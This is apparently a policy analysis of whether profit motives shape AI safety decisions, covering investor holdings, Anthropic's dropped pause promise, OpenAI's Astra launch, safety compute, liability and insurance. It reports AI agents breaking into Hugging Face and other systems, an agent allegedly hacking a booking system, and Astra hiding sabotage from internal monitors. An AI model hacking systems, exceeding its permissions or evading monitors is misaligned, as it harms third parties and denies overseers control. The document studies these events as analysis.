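| Sequoia Capital | Invested $3bn in Anthropic | Backed Cyera and Island |
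| Coatue Management | Invested $4.75bn in Anthropic | Backed Island |
| Menlo Ventures | Anthropic stake reportedly worth over $14bn | Backed Abnormal, an email security company |

Ordinary business reasons are enough to explain why these investors hold this mix of investments. Large cloud companies have to sell security because their customers demand it, and venture funds invest in most fast-growing kinds of software.

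An investor who holds both AI developers and security companies may lose or gain overall from an incident, depending on the size of each holding. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in an AI developer and $1 billion in security companies. An incident cuts the developer's value by 20% and raises the security companies' by 10%. The fund loses $200 million on the developer and gains $100 million on the security companies, which halves its loss. If it had $3 billion in security companies, it would gain $300 million on them and profit by $100 million overall.

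Google is far from that position. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* estimates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google. Google's stake was therefore worth roughly $225 billion on 4 December, and a 30% fall would cost it about $68 billion. If the incident that caused the fall also doubled the value of Wiz, which Google bought for $32 billion, Google would recover less than half of its loss. It might recover more if customers left Claude for Gemini.

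Amazon has some protection of a different kind, because much of its investment is in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. If Anthropic failed, any notes Amazon had not converted would normally entitle it to repayment before shareholders received anything. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.8% of Anthropic.

A mixed portfolio offers much less protection when an incident alarms investors across the market. On 5 November, CrowdStrike's shares fell further than those of its technology peers, so owning them would have added to an AI investor's losses that day. The protection works best when the problem is confined to one developer. On 4 December, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell around 8% after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, while Anthropic's shares rose 4.1%. That report concerned revenue, though, and a serious safety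 incident at OpenAI might have hurt Anthropic too.

Investors with the most diversified portfolios may have a reason to want more safety. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares. Many savers in those funds also own shares in banks, airlines and retailers through other funds. When an AI agent breaks into one of those companies, these savers bear part of a loss that Anthropic's founders would not. But they hold Class A shares at best, and they can't outvote the founders.

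### Sam Altman and World

A founder can also have a stake in both the AI that contributes to a harm and a product that protects against it. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the identity project World (originally Worldcoin) in 2019 and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. World photographs people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb and gives each person a digital ID that proves to websites that they are human. Websites need such proof more as AI gets better at imitating people, and OpenAI has done as much as any company to improve those imitations.

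World's published plan set aside 9.8% of its ten billion tokens, which trade like a cryptocurrency, for the team that first developed it, and 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity. The plan did not disclose Altman's personal share. Each one-dollar rise in the token's price increases the value of the team's allocation by as much as $980 million. Users pay nothing for an ID and many have received free tokens, so revenue has to come mainly from the apps and websites that use the system. No public figure for that revenue is known.

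In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes realistic video, and the token's price more than doubled within about a week. Some buyers may have expected fake videos to increase demand for proof of humanity. Others probably wanted to bet on OpenAI, whose shares they couldn't buy, and bought the token as the nearest substitute.

The link disappears over a longer period. The token fell from almost $12 in March 2024 to below $1 by late 2025, even though AI became much better at imitating people during that time. So far, the token had not been a good way for Altman to profit from a danger that OpenAI was increasing, if that was his aim.

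World argues that AI will make people and machines hard to tell apart no matter who builds it, so the internet needs a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. It also operates separately from OpenAI. The founders started the project three years before ChatGPT appeared, which supports their case to some extent. But in the year the project began, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text, so Altman already knew about the danger.

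The argument answers the suspicion that World is useless or a trick, but it doesn't remove Altman's conflict of interest. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, which would have made World the more direct of his two financial interests then. There is no evidence that his stake in World has influenced a decision at OpenAI, which has far stronger commercial reasons to build better models.

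### Betting on the harm

All the investors described so far would probably prefer an AI developer they own to avoid accidents, but a short seller wants the opposite. The short seller borrows a share, sells it for, say, $80, buys it back after the price has fallen to $76, returns it to the lender and keeps $4, less a fee. The most the short seller can gain is $80, while the possible loss has no limit if the price keeps rising, which is the reverse of a shareholder's position under limited liability.

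In August 2016 the American investment firm Muddy Waters profited from security flaws in medical devices by betting against the manufacturer's shares. MedSec, a small security company, believed it had found ways to attack pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer first and give it time to repair a flaw. MedSec instead took its findings to Muddy Waters, which placed the bet, agreed to pay MedSec according to how much it earned, and then published a report on the flaws. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day.

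St. Jude called the claims false and sued both firms. Researchers at the University of Michigan also doubted one of the demonstrations. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that attackers could reach the implants through a transmitter that patients kept at home, and St. Jude released a fix. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed. Later that year it approved another update for about 465,000 pacemakers.

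Muddy Waters and MedSec did not create the flaws, and the trade may have led to faster repairs. MedSec said it feared that St. Jude would otherwise ignore the problem. But the patients had no say. For more than four months they knew that their implants might be open to attack and could not get them repaired, although Muddy Waters had left out the details an attacker would need.

No comparable trade on an AI incident is publicly documented, and until recently there was little to trade. OpenAI and Hugging Face were private companies in July 2026, so nobody could have borrowed their shares to bet against them before the break-in became public. A bet against Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, would have depended mostly on Microsoft's other businesses.

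Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, someone who discovers a serious flaw in Claude can bet against the company's shares before publishing the flaw. This gives outsiders a financial reason to look for flaws that Anthropic has missed or kept quiet about, but it could also tempt them to exaggerate what they find or publish it before anyone can fix it.

Betting that a flaw would lower Anthropic's share price would be risky. On 4 December alone, the shares moved between $111.52 and $128.27, so ordinary price changes could easily hide the effect of a modest flaw. Investors also already knew that four of Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. A short seller who had expected that news to lower the price, and had bet against the shares at the offer price, would have been losing $43 a share.

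## Have these gains changed decisions about safety?

Investors and security vendors may profit when AI does harm, but they don't run the tests or release the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers decide when to stop a test, how strict to make a model's safeguards and when to release it. A developer's gains from harm make AI less safe only if they change decisions like these.

### What would count as evidence?

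The strongest evidence would be an internal document in which managers weigh money against danger. Meta's internal documents on scam advertising come close, because staff recorded what the ads earned, what penalties they might bring and how much revenue a safety team could give up. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, which set a target for ChatGPT's daily users, is similar but concerns engagement.

Sworn testimony is the next strongest evidence, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. A company's public explanation is weaker, since the company can pick the most flattering reason, though an explanation that makes it look bad deserves more trust. Timing is weaker still, because a developer that launches a model two weeks after an accident may have set the date months before. The opportunity to profit proves almost nothing. For example, Google might win security customers after an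 attack on a rival's cloud, but that doesn't show that Google wants such attacks.

A developer may cut corners because it expects to earn money from the resulting danger, or because a rival will take its customers if it launches late. Critics of the developers often confuse these two motives. The developer in the earlier example, which bears 60% of the damage and gains nothing from incidents, buys a $2 million safety measure because the measure saves it $3 million. If the measure also delayed a launch by a week and $20 million of sales went to a rival, the developer would drop the measure, even though it would still earn nothing from harm.

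Most of that $20 million is a transfer from the developer to its rival, so the measure would still benefit society overall unless customers lost a lot by waiting a week. A rule that bound every developer would remove the worry about rivals, but it would not affect any income from selling protection.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities a model might reach and the safeguards each would require. The policy said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund.

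Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list keeps the existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

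Anthropic would still delay a very powerful model in two situations. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the catastrophic risks under control, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Neither applies if even one careless rival is close behind, although the pressure to hurry would be greatest then.

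Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so a pause would have rested on ambiguous results. The US government had begun to prioritise growth and competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

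Anthropic told Business Insider that it dropped its safety promise partly because of "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This is fairly good evidence that competition changed the decision, because a company that sells itself as careful gains little by admitting it. However, the promise hadn't yet forced Anthropic to stop. The company wrote that it feared having to pause while others did not, and that this had not happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

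The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the policy gave Anthropic a reason to understate danger, because declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that sells protection has a reason to overstate danger.

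In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change, which he had led. One reader replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that Dario Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic sold its shares and that Karnofsky would share in a similar fortune through his wife. Karnofsky replied to the first reader that he had always expected large revisions and had written about escape clauses before. In the same post on another forum, he asked people to judge changes on their merits and not to presume that changing a policy is bad. The point about money shows only that the leaders had an opportunity to gain.

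Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would break. But they also saw that the public had lost a costly signal of serious danger, which a developer sends when it stops work. A developer that reports high risk while keeping its product on sale won't attract the same attention.

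Such reports are part of what replaced the promise. Anthropic now assesses its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders sometimes review the result. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on AI that does AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to be much use in judging the risk. METR could publish this unfavourable verdict, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy usually make the final decision, so a bad review doesn't stop a model's release.

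Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. Nobody has traced an incident to the promise's removal, and no published evidence identifies a model that the old rule would have stopped. By the four tests, Anthropic gained the freedom to keep up with its rivals, knew what it was giving up, and said that competition was a reason, but nobody has shown that the change caused harm. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow or pause AI development that everyone could verify, which fits its view that only a joint pause makes sense, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports.

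### A new Opus model after a call to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and a slowdown across the industry. About ten days later, Anthropic released a new model in its Opus line. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

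Amodei's essay is consistent with Anthropic's work on the model, though it looks hypocritical, because he had asked developers to slow down together. According to thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in even if other developers don't, but it will not slow down alone. It must also have trained the model before the essay appeared. The episode does show that a developer gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown that the government has already rejected.

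Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to release something. According to thezvi, customers had disliked several recent Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. By late October, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic back in front. thezvi also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals in the long run unless its models help build their successors. On that reading, delaying a release slows a developer's research as well as reducing its sales.

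No known harm resulted from the release, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's incentives than of its responsibility for damage. Amodei knew of the dangers, having just written about them. The only evidence on whether a gain changed the decision is the timing and a need for sales, and both concern competition.

### Astra after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, a little over seven weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. Twenty-seven days before the launch, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did have them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model with these abilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

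The company used the weeks in between to test and strengthen Astra's safeguards. When people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been running in July, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

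OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra controls it better and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to hide sabotage, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. The perfect score with the planted targets is therefore less reassuring, because testers have less chance of seeing whether a model recognised the trap if it writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed the problem but still released Astra.

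OpenAI gained from the launch and knew about the risks, which it had described itself. It is less clear whether it would have waited longer without competitors. Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race, and its previous launch, in July, had greatly increased sales. This evidence is circumstantial. The lawsuits over users' deaths allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's tests to beat a rival, but no published document shows anyone at the company doing so with Astra.

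Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak would get access first and ordinary subscribers within days. OpenAI therefore used a dangerous ability to attract security customers. But giving defenders a few days' start also reduces the danger, so we can't tell from the order of release which aim mattered more.

A quick release isn't always careless, either. Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security lead, told ChinaTalk that the US government was wrong to temporarily hold back Mythos and GPT-5.6. In his view, defenders were using AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers mostly relied on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws. If he is right, a delay can harm the public as well as the developer.

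### Delays that cost money

The attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI runs its tests. In June its on-call staff had let an ExploitGym run continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the safety, security and research teams all receive the most serious alerts. They are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

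Researchers can move much of the computing power freed by these stops to other models. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power that its training experiments used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The experiments presumably lost more than 2% of their value, since researchers had originally chosen to use that computing power for Astra.

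The delay probably cost more. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's sales had risen by 35% since the start of July, to a yearly rate of over $40 billion, after GPT-5.6 came out. That is an increase of roughly $10 billion a year. If Astra's launch had a similar effect, each month of delay postponed about $860 million in sales. This estimate is generous, because GPT-5.6 may not have caused all of the growth and some customers wait rather than buy elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't published its own estimate.

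In October OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was holding back a next-generation model for more work on safety and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Asianet Newsable reports that she also ruled out a major shift of computing power towards safety, so OpenAI was mainly giving up time. Friar had reason to sound careful because the company was preparing to sell shares, but she also had reason not to publicise a delay, so her statement is reasonably credible.

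Some delays cost a developer little money. Before July's attack became public, OpenAI had suspended its own staff's access to a model built to work alone for long periods, because it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. The suspension did not keep any customers waiting. Anthropic probably gave up more revenue when it kept Mythos Preview off the open market.

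A delay can also benefit the developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused in August. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Replacing such people takes a long time, so OpenAI could have had a selfish reason to pause.

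Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so the planned sales alone can't explain why only one slowed down. OpenAI had just had a serious accident and found a new danger in Astra. Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems, but through internet access that staff had given them by mistake.

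### How much computing power goes to safety?

Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in a one-week sample, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The week ended a day before OpenAI said its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so the figure can't include any extra work Anthropic did in response.

The 6% figure also leaves out salaries and the filters that check customers' requests, since those filters run on the computers that serve customers. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and ability equally as work on ability, so the 6% is a low estimate. A precaution that takes time, such as waiting a month before a launch, may use hardly any computing power. The share also doesn't measure results. Anthropic screens every action by the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main research platform,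 and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Outsiders can't tell from the 6% whether it blocked the right ones.

Journalists disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out itself, while EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. Only the 6% is safe to quote as an overall share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

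Other developers have published little to compare with the 6% figure. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, but that percentage isn't directly comparable because it leaves out the rest of OpenAI's research. If the monitored work made up 30% of OpenAI's research computing, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total, not counting OpenAI's other safety research.

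The nearest thing to a target is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. No comparable figure is known for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's remark to investors about limited funds for safety is hard to take literally, since it has enough cash to hire many more safety researchers. Computing power is scarcer, because chips used to test models for dangerous behaviour could instead train new models or serve customers. The unclear returns on safety work, which Anthropic also mentioned, matter more, because a company can measure a new model's revenue within weeks but can't identify the accidents its safety team prevented.

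### What insiders say

Saxe gives the fullest account of why developers did not take known precautions. He told ChinaTalk that people who train and test models work long hours and always know how their company ranks against the others. As a result, he said, some of the industry's most valuable experiments had security like that of a graduate students' computer lab. Researchers had already worked out ways to monitor a model's reasoning, watch the tools it uses and confine it more tightly, but developers had not adopted all of them. At Meta, Saxe had found that a safety specialist could struggle to get such measures into a model.

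Saxe said he couldn't speak directly about what had happened inside the other companies, so his explanation is informed opinion rather than testimony about the July attack. It accounts for the warnings that OpenAI missed without assuming that anyone wanted them missed. He also said there had been similar incidents at the British government's AI Security Institute, which has no models to launch or protection to sell. If he is right about the Institute, this kind of carelessness can occur without a profit motive, though competition may make it worse.

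Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger has stayed at the company to work on the danger.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. The company had slowed down twice that summer, which supports its reply, but it did so only after an accident and an alarming test result.

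Coxon and Robinson both left well-paid jobs, which suggests that they meant what they said, but not that they were right. Their complaints, like Saxe's, are about recklessness and haste. Neither is reported to have accused his employer of tolerating danger in order to sell protection from it.

### Competition or the sale of protection?

No published source shows a developer accepting more danger in order to sell protection. The table gives the best available evidence for each motive.

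| Decision | Evidence of competition | Evidence of a wish to sell protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Stated reason: "heightened competition" | Timing: its first security tool appeared the same month |
| OpenAI tests agents without full monitoring | Saxe's account of time pressure | None known |
| OpenAI launches Astra | Timing: a recent launch had raised sales | Opportunity: security customers got it first |
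| Anthropic releases a new Opus model | Timing: its recent models had disappointed customers | None known |

The February coincidence is slightly more suspicious than the table suggests, because Anthropic's rewritten policy also dropped the references to computer attacks without explanation. A critic could argue that Anthropic removed them so that it could build a security business. But computer attacks had never been a formal category in the old policy, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than two months later, Anthropic kept its best hacking model off the open market, which counts against the critic's argument.

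OpenAI's treatment of Astra also fits the theory badly. A company that wanted more attacks would not have trained its public model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. OpenAI may also gain from the refusals if they lead security teams to use its restricted models, but that gain would come from a precaution.

The sums involved also make competition the more likely motive. Around the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI added $10 billion to its yearly rate of sales, about twice what it and Anthropic together would earn from a tenth of the AI security market.

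The desire to beat rivals and the desire to profit from selling protection may become harder to separate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now compete to sell security, and having the best hacking model is a selling point. A developer that rushed out such a model to keep its security customers would be acting on both motives, and the temptation to do so could grow if security sales grow.

The lack of documents is also weaker evidence than it would be in an older industry. OpenAI started Daybreak only in May 2026, whereas Meta's staff had been writing about scam advertising for four years before Reuters reported on their documents. If California's lawsuit gets past its early stages, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question managers under oath about why the tests continued after the June alarm.

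## Would liability or insurance make safety pay?

If California wins its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI will pay for more of the harm its agents did. A court award raises s, the share of harm a developer bears, in the expression the developer tries to minimize, x + p(x)(sH − G). But greater legal liability may not make developers more careful, because a developer can pass the expense on to its customers or be unable to pay it.

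### One developer and many competing customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University models a single AI developer, the provider, that sells access to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency penalties or lost reputation. Everyone tries to maximise profit, and the decisions come in this order:

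1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each agency chooses how much extra safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and prices follow from the total.

An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The provider's safety training is n and the agency's own is k, both measured in training examples, with n equal to 1 before any extra training. The cost would be a with perfect training and a + b with no extra training. A higher β means errors become rarer more quickly as training increases. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the provider's general examples help an agency less than examples from its own business.

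Tsoy works backwards from the last decision, in which each agency adds to the provider's training until it reaches a target level. If the provider does more training, the agencies spend less on their own, and their chatbots become safer only once the provider's training exceeds their target.

The provider may stop training its model too early, because the training helps every agency but the provider collects only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $5 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If its fees capture 40% of the savings, the provider gets back only $4 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would together be willing to pay the missing $1 million, but each one negotiates alone. The provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token, because per-token pricing leads agencies to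 use the model less.

Competing agencies generally make the opposite mistake and spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can win sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when a traveller changes agency. This isn't necessarily too much spending for the public, because the industry's profit leaves out any harm to travellers that the agencies never pay for. Competition also makes each agency less profitable, so the total amount of safety training can fall as more agencies enter the market.

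In an appendix, Tsoy considers making the provider liable for errors. If a regulator only moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety and profits don't change, because the provider raises its fees by the amount the agencies save in damages. If the industry has to pay for harm it previously didn't pay for, the provider and the agencies have a joint reason to prevent that harm. But the extra cost also makes the business less profitable, which weakens that reason. Safety improves overall if training can prevent most of the harm that the industry now has to pay for.

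The model covers everyday errors that become steadily rarer with training, not catastrophes. It also assumes that AI doesn't drive any firm out of business and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because the agents were taking a test and no customer was using them. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay damages, it could still try to recover the money by raising prices, but Anthropic and Google wouldn't have that expense and could undercut it.

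### When the damage is more than a company owns

In a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell analysed how careful a company will be if it can't pay for all the damage it might do. Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $20 million of expected damage a year, so society is better off if the company takes it.

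Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. But a company that owns $800 million can lose only $800 million, even if the damage is greater. If a precaution costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of that loss by one percentage point, it saves the company an average of $8 million a year, so the company won't pay for it.

Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider this precaution reasonable, a company that buys it owes nothing after an accident. Without the precaution, the company faces a 2% chance each year of losing $800 million, an expected cost of $16 million a year, so it buys the precaution.

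| Company's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Buys the precaution? | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $4m | No | $8m | No |
| $800m | $8m | No | $16m | Yes |
| $2bn | $20m | Yes | $40m | Yes |

Negligence therefore influences some companies that are too poor for strict liability to affect, but only if courts know which precautions to expect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice courts compare a company with the best practices of its industry. If no developer monitors its tests properly, a court may decide that unmonitored tests are normal. Negligence also gives a developer that meets the industry's standard little reason to look for better precautions. Under strict liability, the developer still pays for the accidents that remain, so it gains from any further precaution that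 costs less than the damage it prevents. Strict liability also gives it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, while negligence doesn't if it runs each test carefully.

The largest developers are probably too rich for the judgment-proof problem to matter much, except in an enormous disaster, but smaller developers still have it. In 2025, Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure against. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that several start-ups could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since accumulated over $200 billion in cash and newly raised money, so it could now pay too.

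### Who should pay?

American courts will probably apply negligence law to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Calo thinks negligence law can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

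Victims may not need to know how a model works to prove their case. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court does not need to examine the car's data to infer that something was at fault. It might infer the same about an agent that breaks into a stranger's server.

Deciding which company was at fault is harder. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The fault could lie with the developer that trained the model, the cloud company that ran it, the business that turned it into an agent or the user who gave the instruction, among others. Lior thinks the developer is often best placed to take the main responsibility, but that the others may deserve a share if their choices contributed.

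If Tsoy is right, how liability is divided between developer and deployer matters less than lawyers seem to think, as long as the companies have contracts with each other and enough money. A developer that has to pay more in damages charges more, and a deployer that has to pay more bargains for a lower fee. But the division matters a great deal if one of them can't pay. If a court holds a start-up deployer with $1 million in assets liable for all of $50 million in damage, the victim gets 2% of the loss, and the developer has no reason to change its model.

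The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the people who use it and may never learn who they are, so it can't charge them for the risk or insist on safeguards after they download the model. In Tsoy's model, agencies that rely on an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, because nobody pays the provider to improve the open-weight model for everyone.

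A new European Union product liability directive takes effect in December 2026. According to Axios, it will make compensation easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. This should raise costs for companies that sell there, because more victims should win their claims.

### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem or make it worse. Suppose the law requires the company that owns $400 million to insure itself for the full $2 billion. An insurer that charges just enough to cover its expected costs would set the premium at $40 million a year (2% of $2 billion), or $20 million if the company takes the precaution. The company now saves $20 million by spending $10 million, so it takes the precaution, which it would not have done under either liability rule alone.

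This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. If it can't, it has to charge a careful company the same premium as a careless one, and being insured gives the company less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The company also wouldn't choose to insure itself for $2 billion, since without insurance its expected loss is only $8 million a year.

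Developers want insurance but have had trouble getting enough. Writing in Tufts Now, Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover for new AI risks as its lawsuits might require. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

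Insurers are cautious because they have few past losses to learn from and fear very large ones. Some have begun to exclude certain AI risks from their ordinary policies. Wolff notes that such exclusions can be hard to apply when nobody can prove whether a criminal used AI to write malware. Trout expects that existing policies cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far. But he is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the worst disasters are largely uninsured.

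This gap in the market may improve safety at rich developers, because a developer that can't insure against an accident has to pay for the harm itself. The gap is worse for victims of small companies, because there may be no insurer to pay them when the company can't.

Some insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. Wolff describes most of these as limited and says many of the risks they cover may have been insured already. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and certifies them against its own standard. The company did not fund his paper, but it stands to gain if more businesses believe they need cover or a certificate.

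Insurers and security vendors can both sell more by making customers afraid, but only the insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. A premium is therefore better evidence of risk than a sales pitch, though Trout points out that insurers entering a new market may charge too little at first to win customers and collect data on losses.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance can make a company more careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout argues that it can still reduce harm, but only if two things are true. First, something must already be distorting the company's decisions, such as a lack of assets, a race against rivals or an overconfident founder. Second, the insurer must prevent enough losses to outweigh the added carelessness, by inspecting the company, setting conditions or paying for safety research.

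He finds that insurers work hardest to prevent accidents when a few large policies carry a lot of risk and the insurer specialises in one industry. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts its premiums based on the results. *Mutuals*, insurers owned by their customers, also have a good record, partly because the customers keep the savings from preventing accidents.

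In studies of pollution, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while insurance against rare and serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced the harm. Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them by surprise, and affordable terrorism cover was then hard to find until the US government intervened.

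For frontier AI, Trout sees the greatest potential in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. One example, which he gave seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during a test and commits several major cybercrimes. He thinks developers' incentives are distorted less by a lack of money to pay for accidents than by the race for market share, founders' optimism and the fact that one developer's safety research also helps its rivals. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

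Trout doesn't expect insurers to fill this role unless the law makes developers buy cover, and he thinks a badly designed law would achieve little.

| | Requirement he expects to fail | Requirement he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
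| Amount of cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for the named catastrophes |
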